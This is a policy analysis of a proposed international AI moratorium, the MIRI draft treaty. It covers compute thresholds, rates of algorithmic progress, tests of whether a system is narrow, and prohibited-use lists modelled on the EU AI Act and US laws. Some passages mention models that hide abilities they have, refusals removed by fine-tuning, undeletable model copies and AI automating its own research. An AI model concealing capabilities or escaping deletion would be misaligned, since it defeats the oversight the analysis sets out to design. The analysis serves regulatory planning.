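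A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms and data improve. To set a schedule for lowering it, the authority would need to know how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate how fast the computing needed for a given capability falls. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F according to C = k log F + b, where k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Llama models, they estimated k at 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that pace, the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. But k was quite different for the newest Llama family, and the plausible range for the yearly improvement ran from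 none to a factor of 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, the author found the models that had reached it with the least computing so far and drew a trend line through them over time. The median line implied that the computing needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

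The individual results in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* ranged from about 2 times a year to almost 30,000, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that newer models were better tuned to benchmarks, which would exaggerate the improvement. But the commenter agreed with the paper that 3 times a year, a widely used 2024 estimate that covered only initial training, was too low for this purpose. Scher and colleagues had cited that rate in the draft treaty a month earlier. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

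The table shows how the 10^24 FLOP limit would have to change to hold capability constant for two years. The last column gives the largest unmonitored cluster that would still need two years to reach the new limit.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Limit after two years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Cluster that would need two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Cited by Scher and colleagues | 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
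| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 x 10^22 FLOP | 20 days | 0.44 H100s |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 0.16 H100s |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 3.9 x 10^21 FLOP | 3 days | 0.06 H100s |

If training became 10 times more efficient each year, within two years a developer could match a model trained at the Strict Threshold using only the compute allowed by today's Monitored Threshold. Unless the thresholds were lowered, developers could then match formerly prohibited models without asking permission. The chip limit would be even harder to enforce. If efficiency improved 6 times a year, the authority would have to look for clusters with less computing power than a single H100, when finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips is already difficult.

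This is the main reason the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues argue that if a treaty limits computing but leaves people free to improve algorithms, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold on its own, according to the 2024 estimate. A research ban would be intended to make both steady improvement and sudden advances less likely.

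A limit on training runs might itself slow the improvement in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the run. At 10^16 FLOP, the gains may total only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over the last decade. If much of the measured progress came from using a few good algorithms on ever larger runs, it should slow once the runs stop growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computing to develop and validate. A ban on large runs would therefore make the next such advance harder to discover.

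This is encouraging for the treaty, but the evidence is limited. The experiments on scale stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about 10^23 are extrapolations. Epoch AI also attributes a good deal of recent progress to better data, including text that stronger models generate to train weaker ones. Developers could keep using existing models to generate such text under a moratorium. A limit on training also would not prevent gains from letting a finished model use more computing on each answer.

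An authority would therefore have to keep measuring progress and lower the thresholds as needed. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. When progress did not accelerate, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agency could lower a threshold immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore restore the old limit by withholding consent, even if the same amount of training now produced a much more capable model.

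## Deciding which narrow systems and existing models may continue

The MIRI draft treaty would let people keep using AI models that already exist. In their notes on Article VII, Scher and colleagues give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use of AI chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so the agency could have the chips in monitored data centers connected with slow cables to make sure they only ran finished models. If the agency still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off, even if they were only running a harmless chat service.

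The draft restricts new training much more, but Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out may let developers exceed the Strict Threshold under the Body's oversight. It may also create a presumption of approval for smaller runs that still need permission.

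The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto the agency's decisions. They jointly appoint the Director-General for a four-year term, which they can renew once. Either government could veto an exemption for self-driving vehicles to avoid helping the other's car industry, and Article III does not require it to give a reason.

The carve-out clause also mentions only the Strict and Monitored Thresholds, not the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. Suppose a hospital group wants to use 5 x 10^23 FLOP to adapt an existing model to medical scans. A medical carve-out might give the project a presumption of approval because that amount falls between the two thresholds, but a different paragraph of Article IV prohibits further training on that scale. The final text would have to settle which provision prevails.

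Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agency would maintain. Under the draft's broad definition, methods include a model's architecture, its training algorithm and how developers select data. Prompting a finished model does not count, because it doesn't change the parameters. Inspectors would check the training code against the list before a run began. The list should stop developers from using better algorithms to get around the compute limits. An unfamiliar method would also be evidence that someone had done prohibited research.

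The carve-out clause does not exempt developers from the whitelist. A team with permission to train a large medical model would still have to wait for the agency to approve a new architecture designed for heart scans. That will frustrate people doing useful work, but the caution is reasonable because researchers introduced the transformer for machine translation and it turned out to be good at many other tasks.

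### Testing whether a system is narrow

The draft encourages AI for specific applications but gives officials no way to test whether a system is specific enough. An authority could judge this by looking at five things.

| Criterion | Evidence in the system's favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A complete inventory shows data from one domain, and spot checks agree | Large amounts of web text or code; a general model as the starting point |
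| Range of tasks | Scores near chance on unrelated tests, even after testers try hard to raise them | Useful performance outside the domain |
| Ability to act without supervision | A person starts each task and decides what to do with the result | Long sequences of actions; access to the internet, money or other software |
| Ease of conversion to general use | Fine-tuning gives it little general ability | A short run of fine-tuning makes it a capable general assistant |
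| Hazard within its domain | Specialists find that it gives little help with serious harm | It helps with a dangerous step that most people could not do alone |

Training data is the easiest to check, since the draft already gives the agency access to all the data for runs above 10^22 FLOP. But a developer who starts from a downloaded model may not know what its original developer trained it on. The agency could then learn little about the finished system from an inventory of the new data.

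To measure the range of tasks a system can do, testers need access to the model itself as well as the product. A medical AI assistant may decline to discuss chemistry because the company added a filter, and anyone who obtains the model's parameters can run it without the filter. Testers should also be allowed to fine-tune the model, because it may have been trained to refuse tasks it is able to do.

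Testers could run an experiment to measure how easily a narrow system can be converted into a general one. They would fine-tune the system for general tasks with 10^22 FLOP, the most that the treaty lets anyone use without approval, and train another model from scratch using the same amount of compute. If the two end up about equally capable, the narrow system offers no head start toward a general one. If the fine-tuned system is much more capable, approving it would give that head start to everyone who could copy it. The result would hold only for the fine-tuning methods that testers tried, so the authority would have to repeat the experiment as methods improved.

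The authority should not combine these criteria into a single score. Range of tasks and ease of conversion determine whether a system is narrow, and the training data helps confirm it. A self-driving car, for example, can be narrow even though it acts without supervision. Autonomy and hazard determine what conditions a narrow system needs, or whether the authority should permit it at all.

### The EU's test for narrow tasks

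The nearest existing legal test is Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. The Act treats AI systems for certain sensitive uses, which it lists in Annex III and which include hiring, credit scoring and policing, as high-risk by default. Article 6(3), as enacted in 2024, excuses a system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights and that meets at least one of four conditions:

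- it performs a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents into categories
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies.

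The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, makes this assessment itself. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and show it to the authorities if they ask. The 2024 text also required the provider to register the system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the registration requirement among the changes.

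Under Article 80, a national authority can overturn the provider's assessment. If it has "sufficient reason" to think that the system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines (RGPD, *Article 80*). If it decides that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance. It also informs the Commission and other member states if people use the system outside its territory. A provider that doesn't comply faces fines and provisional measures (European Commission, *Article 80*). Misclassifying a system to avoid the rules carries a specific penalty (ai-act-law.eu).

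A moratorium could borrow this procedure for low-risk products, because it leaves a written record and lets the authority concentrate on doubtful cases. But there will be little evidence of how often providers wrongly exempt themselves, or how often authorities notice, until the high-risk duties for Annex III uses apply. According to an independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments delayed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027.

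The substance of the test is less useful. The test in Article 6(3) is based on how much a system affects a decision about a person, so a very capable general model that sorts job applications into folders could pass. It also depends heavily on "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Omnibus also relies on intention in its amended definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, although the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger them, whatever the provider intends.

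The intended use stated in a manual is reasonable evidence of how customers will use a product, but poor evidence of what a model can do after someone copies it. Article 80 also allows correction only after the fact, which is too late if the danger lies in creating the model, so it could not replace approval before a large training run.

### Classifying five systems

A compute limit alone is a bad test of narrowness, as two biological models show. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins, and its developers reported using about 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, analyses and generates DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, or roughly 2.2 x 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Neither model can do general tasks such as drafting an email, but both exceed the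 Strict Threshold. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep running them, but a successor of the same size would need a carve-out.

The other three systems start from general language models. DeepSeek's chat service has run on DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP according to Scher and colleagues. They estimate about 5 x 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model that can power a coding agent. A coding agent uses a language model to write, run and correct software with little human help. Meditron-70B is a medical model that a Swiss-led team made in 2023 by training Meta's Llama 2 further on about 48 billion tokens, mostly medical text. That further training took about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, in addition to the roughly 8 x 10^23 FLOP used to train Llama 2.

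The classifications in the last column are suggestions for a moratorium that aims to prevent both superintelligence and catastrophic misuse.

| System | Training compute | Narrow? | Main hazard | Suggested classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Harmful proteins | Permitted under conditions, after specialists test it |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 x 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Dangerous viruses | Permitted under conditions, with a ban on training it on dangerous viruses |
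| Chat service using DeepSeek-R1 | 4 x 10^24 FLOP | No | Help for malicious users | Permitted as it stands, without large further training |
| Coding agent using gpt-oss-120B | 5 x 10^24 FLOP | No | Cyberattacks; faster AI research | Permitted under conditions, with limits on tools and on AI research |
| Meditron-70B | 2 x 10^22 FLOP, plus Llama 2 | No | Bad medical advice | Permitted for supervised use |

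Evo 2 is much narrower than Meditron, but it is easier to imagine it contributing to a catastrophe. Because of this risk, its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Someone could try to add them back through fine-tuning. Training the largest version on a billion DNA letters, equivalent to some 33,000 coronavirus genomes, would take about 2.4 x 10^20 FLOP, about a fortieth of the amount that needs approval. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in a little over eight hours. Testers would have to find out how much dangerous ability it restored. Since anyone can download Evo 2, a ban on this kind of fine-tuning would be hard to enforce, so the authority would also need controls on the laboratories that make DNA to order.

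A regime aimed only at superintelligence could leave both biological models alone, and its main concern would be the coding agent. The agent may write software that trains AI, so coding is a broader use than it sounds. The agent can also become more dangerous without any training, for example if its operator gives it a password, a budget or permission to run overnight. The draft's training limits don't cover these changes, because the agent's parameters stay the same.

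Meditron would need approval under the draft if its developers made it today, because its further training used twice the Monitored Threshold. A medical carve-out would probably make approval easy to get. The modest size of the run and the age of Llama 2, its base model, would justify the carve-out. A medical purpose alone is a weak reason, because a company could further train a far more capable model on the same 48 billion tokens.

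### Can anyone still separate narrow from general AI?

One objection is that the distinction between narrow and general AI is out of date. Developers used to build a separate system for each job. Now they often adapt a general model, because it already recognises objects, follows instructions and handles unusual cases, and adapting it is cheaper than starting again. If medicine, driving and robotics all depend on general models, a moratorium that permits only narrow AI may permit very little that anyone wants, unless it also permits the general models those products are built on.

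This objection is right about many products. Three of the five systems above contain a general model, whatever their stated purpose, so officials can't sort systems by what companies call them. But ESM3 and Evo 2 are recent, large and useful models that their developers trained on biological data. Testers can also measure, though imperfectly, whether a system has broad abilities, so test results could still distinguish some systems from others.

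The objection is harder to answer when systems are combined. A coding agent could operate Evo 2, choose among its outputs and order the DNA. The agent would supply the planning and Evo 2 the biological expertise, so together they may do something neither could do alone. An authority would miss this if it tested each system separately. It would have to test dangerous models together with the best general agents that people can legally run, and permission for a biological model might have to include a ban on connecting it to such agents.

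It is also uncertain how much worse AI applications would perform if they had to use narrow systems. If a driving system trained only on driving data crashes more often than one built on a general model, more people will die under the rule. Developers might avoid some of the loss in performance by distilling an existing general model into a small specialised one. Scher and colleagues expect their carve-outs to preserve self-driving cars and other socially useful applications, but they do not estimate how much worse those applications would be if they were not built on a general model.

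### Both sides of the driving-model case

The company in the invented driving-model case can argue that its product has one purpose and familiar hazards. A faulty car can kill people, but regulators know how to investigate crashes and recall vehicles. The general vision-language model underneath may help the car understand a police officer's gestures or a handwritten "bridge closed" sign.

An opponent would reply that the agency would be authorising a very large training run on a general model, whatever the company sold afterwards. Some of that training might improve planning and reasoning unrelated to driving. If the finished model went into every car, thieves would have thousands of chances to extract a copy. Other developers would notice that a project labelled "driving" could get three times the normal compute limit.

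The most important factor is how much general ability the run would add. If anyone can already download the base model, stealing a driving model that is no better at writing code or planning experiments gives the thief little new. The agency could test the base model first, then test saved copies during training and stop the run if scores on tasks unrelated to driving rose significantly. Comparing two versions of a model is easier than proving that a dangerous ability is absent. The company could also keep the large model in a monitored data center and put only a small distilled version in its cars.

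The company has the better case if those conditions are in place. Otherwise, the agency would have to trust a label, and it should refuse the carve-out. Even with the conditions, the carve-out would be a poor precedent for a company whose base model was secret and close to the frontier, because a leak would give outsiders general abilities they did not already have.

### When running an existing model becomes dangerous

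Existing models may keep running on the assumption that none of them is too dangerous to run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what happens if that stops being true. It defines a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if the model can directly cause catastrophic harm, can substantially help to develop a system that could, or could be modified to do either.

The definition also covers systems that pose no immediate threat to humanity. A model that automates AI research would qualify even if it never harmed anyone itself, because its work could produce a dangerous successor. Barnett thinks developers will find such a model especially tempting because its danger is less obvious than that of a model that can design weapons.

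Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, the authority would have to monitor inference as well as training. It could look for prohibited work, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. Barnett and Scher suggest in their research agenda that hardware might eventually enforce the second approach by running only programs with an authorised digital signature. Nobody could rely on this until manufacturers had built secure versions of this hardware and replaced or adapted a great many chips.

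Monitoring would also have to reach much smaller clusters. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so they could just about hold one of these models.

Withdrawing permission would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted a model. Training normally leaves copies on many chips, along with many saved versions. A developer might also have secretly moved a copy elsewhere before agreeing to delete the rest. Even if a government destroyed every copy of a dangerous model, its rivals would still have reason to doubt that it had.

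It is open to dispute whether some existing models already meet the definition. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference alone. Barnett also treats existing systems as safe enough to run. But in September 2026 Amodei was alarmed by signs of recursive self-improvement, which are also signs of the second danger in Barnett's definition. The assumption that existing models are safe to run looks fairly safe for an old medical model but much weaker for the latest coding agents. An authority that permitted every existing model without testing those agents would be taking a serious risk.

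A moratorium that is too strict would lose public support, and Barnett admits that nobody can currently measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development by itself. An authority could respond by separating public use from AI research. Customers could keep using an existing assistant, but its developer could no longer run thousands of copies on its own research problems.

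### Changes that should reopen a classification

A classification describes a system at one time, under particular conditions. The EU AI Act addresses later changes through the concept of "substantial modification", which according to Osborne Clarke is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This works for a product that went through an assessment, but it fits poorly where the provider decided that the system was not high-risk and never did one. It could also miss a large gain in ability that left the purpose the same.

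For a moratorium, the following changes should lead to a new classification:

- further training, once the total since the last classification passes a set amount, so that a developer can't divide a large run into small ones
- new tools or permissions, especially the ability to run code, spend money or use the internet without approval
- a large increase in the computing that the system may use on each task, or in the number of copies working together
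- a new domain, or a connection to another model with dangerous expertise
- publication or theft of the parameters
- an incident or test result that contradicts the evidence behind the original decision.

Permissions should also expire, perhaps after a year, even if the developer changes nothing. Outsiders may discover better ways to fine-tune or prompt the same model, so a system that passed the conversion test one year could fail it the next. Old models with few users could have a short renewal, while popular agents would need new tests.

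If every change led to a full review, developers would put off repairs. The MIRI draft partly addresses this for training runs. The agency approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports any it makes. An authority could do the same for finished systems. A developer could then correct a wrong drug dose or close a security hole immediately and report the repair afterwards, as long as it gave the system no new tools and stayed within a small training budget.

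## Writing a list of prohibited uses

People can use a permitted system to cause harm, so a moratorium may also need a list of prohibited uses. Such a list sets out what companies and officials must not do with a general-purpose model, though it can't limit what the model is able to do.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a good example. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission first proposed to ban four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring, and some live biometric identification by police. The Act that passed in 2024 bans eight, and an amendment adds two more from 2 December 2026. Each ban is defined by a purpose or technique, and most are also defined by an effect or a setting.

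| Banned practice | Purpose or technique | Effect or setting | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | None |
| Exploitation | Takes advantage of age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same as for manipulation | None |
| Social scoring | Rates people by their social behaviour or personality | Leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context | None |
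| Crime prediction | Predicts offending solely from profiling or personality | Any | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Face scraping | Builds a facial recognition database by untargeted collection | Images from the internet or CCTV | None |
| Emotion recognition | Infers emotions from biometric data | Workplaces and education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Infers race, politics, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | Any | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
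| Live biometric identification | Identifies people at a distance, for law enforcement | Public places | Three purposes, with authorisation |
| Intimate imagery | Makes or alters realistic intimate material | Shows an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented | Edits that do not increase exposure or change the sexual activity shown |
| Child abuse material | Makes or alters such material | Any | Lawful work such as criminal investigations |

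### Effects, techniques and settings

A ban applies only if all its elements are present, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Under the ban on manipulation, the technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not require intent to deceive, according to DLA Piper (2025). That is sensible for AI, because a system may learn a manipulative technique that no engineer chose.

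The effect is much harder to establish. Suppose a gambling app uses a chatbot to message customers soon after they lose money. An official can read the messages and check when the app sent them. But to find out whether the messages changed anyone's decisions, the official would need to compare customers who received them with similar customers who did not. The company may have run that experiment, but it has little reason to volunteer the results. It could also argue that its messages are "lawful persuasion", which Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as outside the ban.

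A moratorium could avoid some of this argument by banning specific techniques. For example, it could forbid gambling companies from using a model to time messages according to a customer's losses. This narrower rule would miss other kinds of manipulation, but an inspector could apply it quickly.

The ban on emotion recognition is easier to apply because it depends on a technique and a setting. An employer may not use software to detect anger in the voices of call-centre staff. But the ban does not cover the customers on the same calls, because they are not at work, or software that detects anger in employees' emails, because text is not biometric data. The ban also has an exception for safety, so an employer could install a stress monitor to prevent accidents and later consult its records when choosing whom to promote. The exception would be harder to misuse if it also limited who could see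 the results and how long the employer could keep them.

Officials have had little practice applying any of this. The original bans became enforceable in August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Courts therefore had no penalties to review. The main interpretation was still the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

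Authorities have punished some of the same conduct under older laws. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million over its database of faces scraped from the internet. A list of prohibited uses may therefore add less than it appears to when existing law already covers the harm.

Enforcement is also split among regulators. Under Ireland's draft law, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, the central bank would enforce the bans in financial services, the Workplace Relations Commission would enforce them at work, and the media and data protection regulators would each enforce other parts. A developer unsure whether a product is banned would first have to work out which regulator to ask. A moratorium should give developers one office to approach, even if specialists elsewhere make the decision.

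### Banning an outcome the seller did not intend

Sellers can easily evade a ban based on purpose if they get to describe the purpose. The two newest bans in Article 5 deal with this better than the others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, forbids companies to sell a system intended to make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. It also forbids them to sell a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by calling its product a photo editor if customers can easily use it to undress people in photographs.

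The rule for users is narrower and covers only those who use a system for the purpose of making the material. Someone who gets a prohibited image by accident does not break it. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, also exclude cartoonish depictions and allow doctors in an emergency to make intimate images of a patient who cannot consent. Police may generate child abuse material if national law permits it for an investigation, and testers may do so to check whether a system complies.

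The weak point is deciding which safeguards are adequate. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while a recital accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. An image generator that blocks 99.99% of attempts to undress someone would still produce 100 prohibited images a day if users made a million attempts daily. Officials might disagree about whether that is reliable. Regulators could settle the matter in advance by publishing a test and a maximum failure rate.

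Downloadable models are even harder to judge, because someone with a copy of the parameters may be able to remove a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning, and the regulation does not say how much fine-tuning counts as a "significant" modification. A moratorium could borrow this test for uses such as fraud, where better safeguards prevent many cases even if some get through. But it would be a poor test for help with biological weapons, where one failure could be catastrophic.

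The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include these bans, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents national governments, added them to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed a similar ban on intimate imagery. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported using the Omnibus to add the bans. Finland objected that adding prohibitions would delay the legislation and make the law less predictable for companies.

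EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the bans and ignored the Act's procedure for reviewing Article 5. Even so, the bans apply about nine months after the Council's position. That is fast for legislation but slow compared with AI development, so a moratorium would need a standing procedure for adding uses to the list, which should notify companies and let them object.

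### When police may identify people live

Article 5 generally forbids police to use AI to identify people in public places live and at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a street camera with a watchlist. A country may pass a law allowing it for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
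- finding a suspect in one of 16 categories of crime, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime, provided that the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

If a country passes no such law, its police may not use the technology for any of these purposes. In one of the European Commission's examples, police may not use live identification to catch a shoplifter, but they may use it within a defined area and period if someone has kidnapped a child and is probably moving the child by car. In another example, they may not scan everyone at a festival in the hope of finding wanted criminals, but they may be able to look for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to think he will be there.

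Before using a system, police must assess its effects on fundamental rights. Even if they have permission to install the cameras, a court or an independent administrative body must authorise each use, and only if it is necessary and proportionate. The European Commission infers from earlier rulings that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation would not be independent enough to give this authorisation. Afterwards, police must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based on a match alone.

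The Act's rules for high-risk systems also require two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under national or EU law. But the Omnibus has postponed those rules until December 2027. A country that authorises live identification before then should put the two-person check in its own law.

In an emergency, police may start before they have permission if asking first is objectively impossible. They must keep the use to a minimum and apply for authorisation within 24 hours, explaining why they did not apply earlier. The European Commission counts the 24 hours from when police switch the cameras on and the system compares the first face, and it expects police to prove that time from the system's logs. If the court or independent body refuses, police must stop at once and delete the images, the results and any watchlist they built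 for that search. If police challenge the refusal, a trustee may hold the data until there is a final decision, normally without police having access to it.

This is a good model for urgent exceptions in a moratorium, because an official can check every step and a refusal has consequences. Its one obvious gap is that Article 5 sets a deadline for the request but not for the answer, so a two-day event could be over before anyone rules on the search. National laws could close the gap by ending the permission automatically if no decision comes within, say, another 24 hours.

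### Are the exceptions too broad?

Police argue that a few searches can't wait and that the harm they prevent outweighs the intrusion. After an attack at a Christmas market, for example, live identification at railway stations might show where the attacker is going while officers can still stop him. EU lawmakers accepted this argument for a limited set of serious cases.

Some of the best figures come from London, where EU law does not apply. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. The system scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. This suggests the technology can find wanted people with few mistakes, although ten errors are too few to measure racial bias precisely. But London's police typically scan crowds against long watchlists, which is close to the festival search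 that the European Commission considers unlawful. The figures therefore support a wider permission than the EU's, and are of little use for estimating how often the EU's narrow exceptions would help.

Better accuracy also does not address the objection that people may avoid a protest if cameras can identify them there. It would have made matters worse in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), where the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom police identified and arrested with the help of facial recognition.

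AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) criticises what the ban leaves out. Police may still search recorded footage for a face, and AlgorithmWatch says suspicion of any crime is enough to justify a search. They could therefore identify a shoplifter, or everyone at a demonstration, by waiting until the search no longer counts as "real-time". The Act also exempts systems used solely for national security, and companies may export banned systems to countries outside the EU.

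The ban has another gap because it depends on the purpose of a search. It does not apply to a charity that uses live facial recognition on its own initiative to look for missing children, although other rules do. If police ask the charity to run the same search under their supervision, it needs prior authorisation, even though passers-by lose the same privacy in both cases.

The critics are right about these gaps, which matter more than the three listed exceptions because those at least require someone independent to examine each search. A better ban would cover anyone who identifies strangers from cameras in public places, whether live or later, and could then permit particular purposes with suitable safeguards. Any test of whether an AI moratorium's exceptions are too broad should likewise cover activities left out of the moratorium from the start, such as military work, as well as its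 listed exceptions.

### Listing what people may still do

Narrower laws can be more specific. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, which covers AI in therapy, lists both allowed and forbidden tasks. A licensed therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims, keep records and prepare notes. If the therapist records or transcribes sessions for the AI, the client must first give written consent. The therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

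A therapist can check most ordinary tasks against these lists without a lawyer. Products that resemble therapy are harder to classify. The law also forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company could call its chatbot a "wellness companion" and let it have much the same conversations with users. The state could judge the chatbot by how it responds to a distressed user rather than by its label, but the lists are less useful for that.

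California's AB 1215 placed a moratorium on one use of facial recognition. Starting in 2020, it barred police from using biometric surveillance with body cameras or the footage they recorded, so it covered later searches as well as live ones. Police could still use software to blur faces before releasing a video, and could scan the fingerprints of someone they had lawfully detained who had no identification. Because these exceptions described particular tasks, police had little room to use them to reintroduce facial recognition. But the law did not cover fixed street cameras, and it lapsed at the end of 2022.

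San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city departments was so broad that it covered iPhones employees could unlock with their faces, and the city had to amend it. The ban was also hard to enforce. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other forces to run searches for them at least five times. A list of prohibited uses should therefore specify whether it also forbids asking someone else to do the prohibited thing.

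Toys present a similar problem of definition. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, which proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots. A 2025 California law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations. A manufacturer might avoid a moratorium that used this definition by making a doll forget each conversation. That could be an improvement if the main worry is children becoming attached to the toy, but the doll could still give a child dangerous advice.

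### Recording why a use is prohibited

Officials need to record how they apply even a clear rule. The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), written for police, courts and prisons by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, includes six questions that screen for prohibited uses, such as whether a system makes decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, or impairs someone's right to contest a decision. If any answer is yes, the agency has to consider whether a change in design, procedure or deployment would solve the problem. If no change would, it should treat the system as prohibited.

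Some of the questions are as vague as the EU's effects. One is whether a system "systematically undermines human dignity", and two careful officials could easily disagree about that. The standard for a remedy also shifts. The framework first requires the agency to "adequately" mitigate the risk, then to document that the risk is "fully mitigated", which is a standard few safeguards could meet.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix B* is more useful on what to do after a prohibition. The agency should stop buying the system, record which of the six concerns applied, and explain why it could not resolve them. It should then look for another way to solve the original problem and warn others in its field about the prohibited application. The classification memo in the council's *Appendix E* (2026) names the system, its developer and its assessors, and gives the assessors' reasons, the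 outside views they heard and the action they recommend. The team leader and an approver sign the memo, and the agency should treat it as a public record while protecting confidential material.

The Council designed the memo for agencies deciding what to buy, so a regulator would need to add to it. There is no field for the version of the system, although an update could make the findings obsolete. An official should also record the evidence for each element of the ban separately. For an invented tool that scores anger in the voices of call-centre staff and customers, the core of a decision under Article 5 might look like this:

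| Question | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it infer emotions from biometric data? | Yes | Version 2.1 gave each speaker an anger score in tests on 200 recorded calls |
| Does it do so at work? | Yes, for staff | Contract with the call centre; screenshots of staff scores |
| Is there a medical or safety reason? | No | Managers use the scores in performance reviews |
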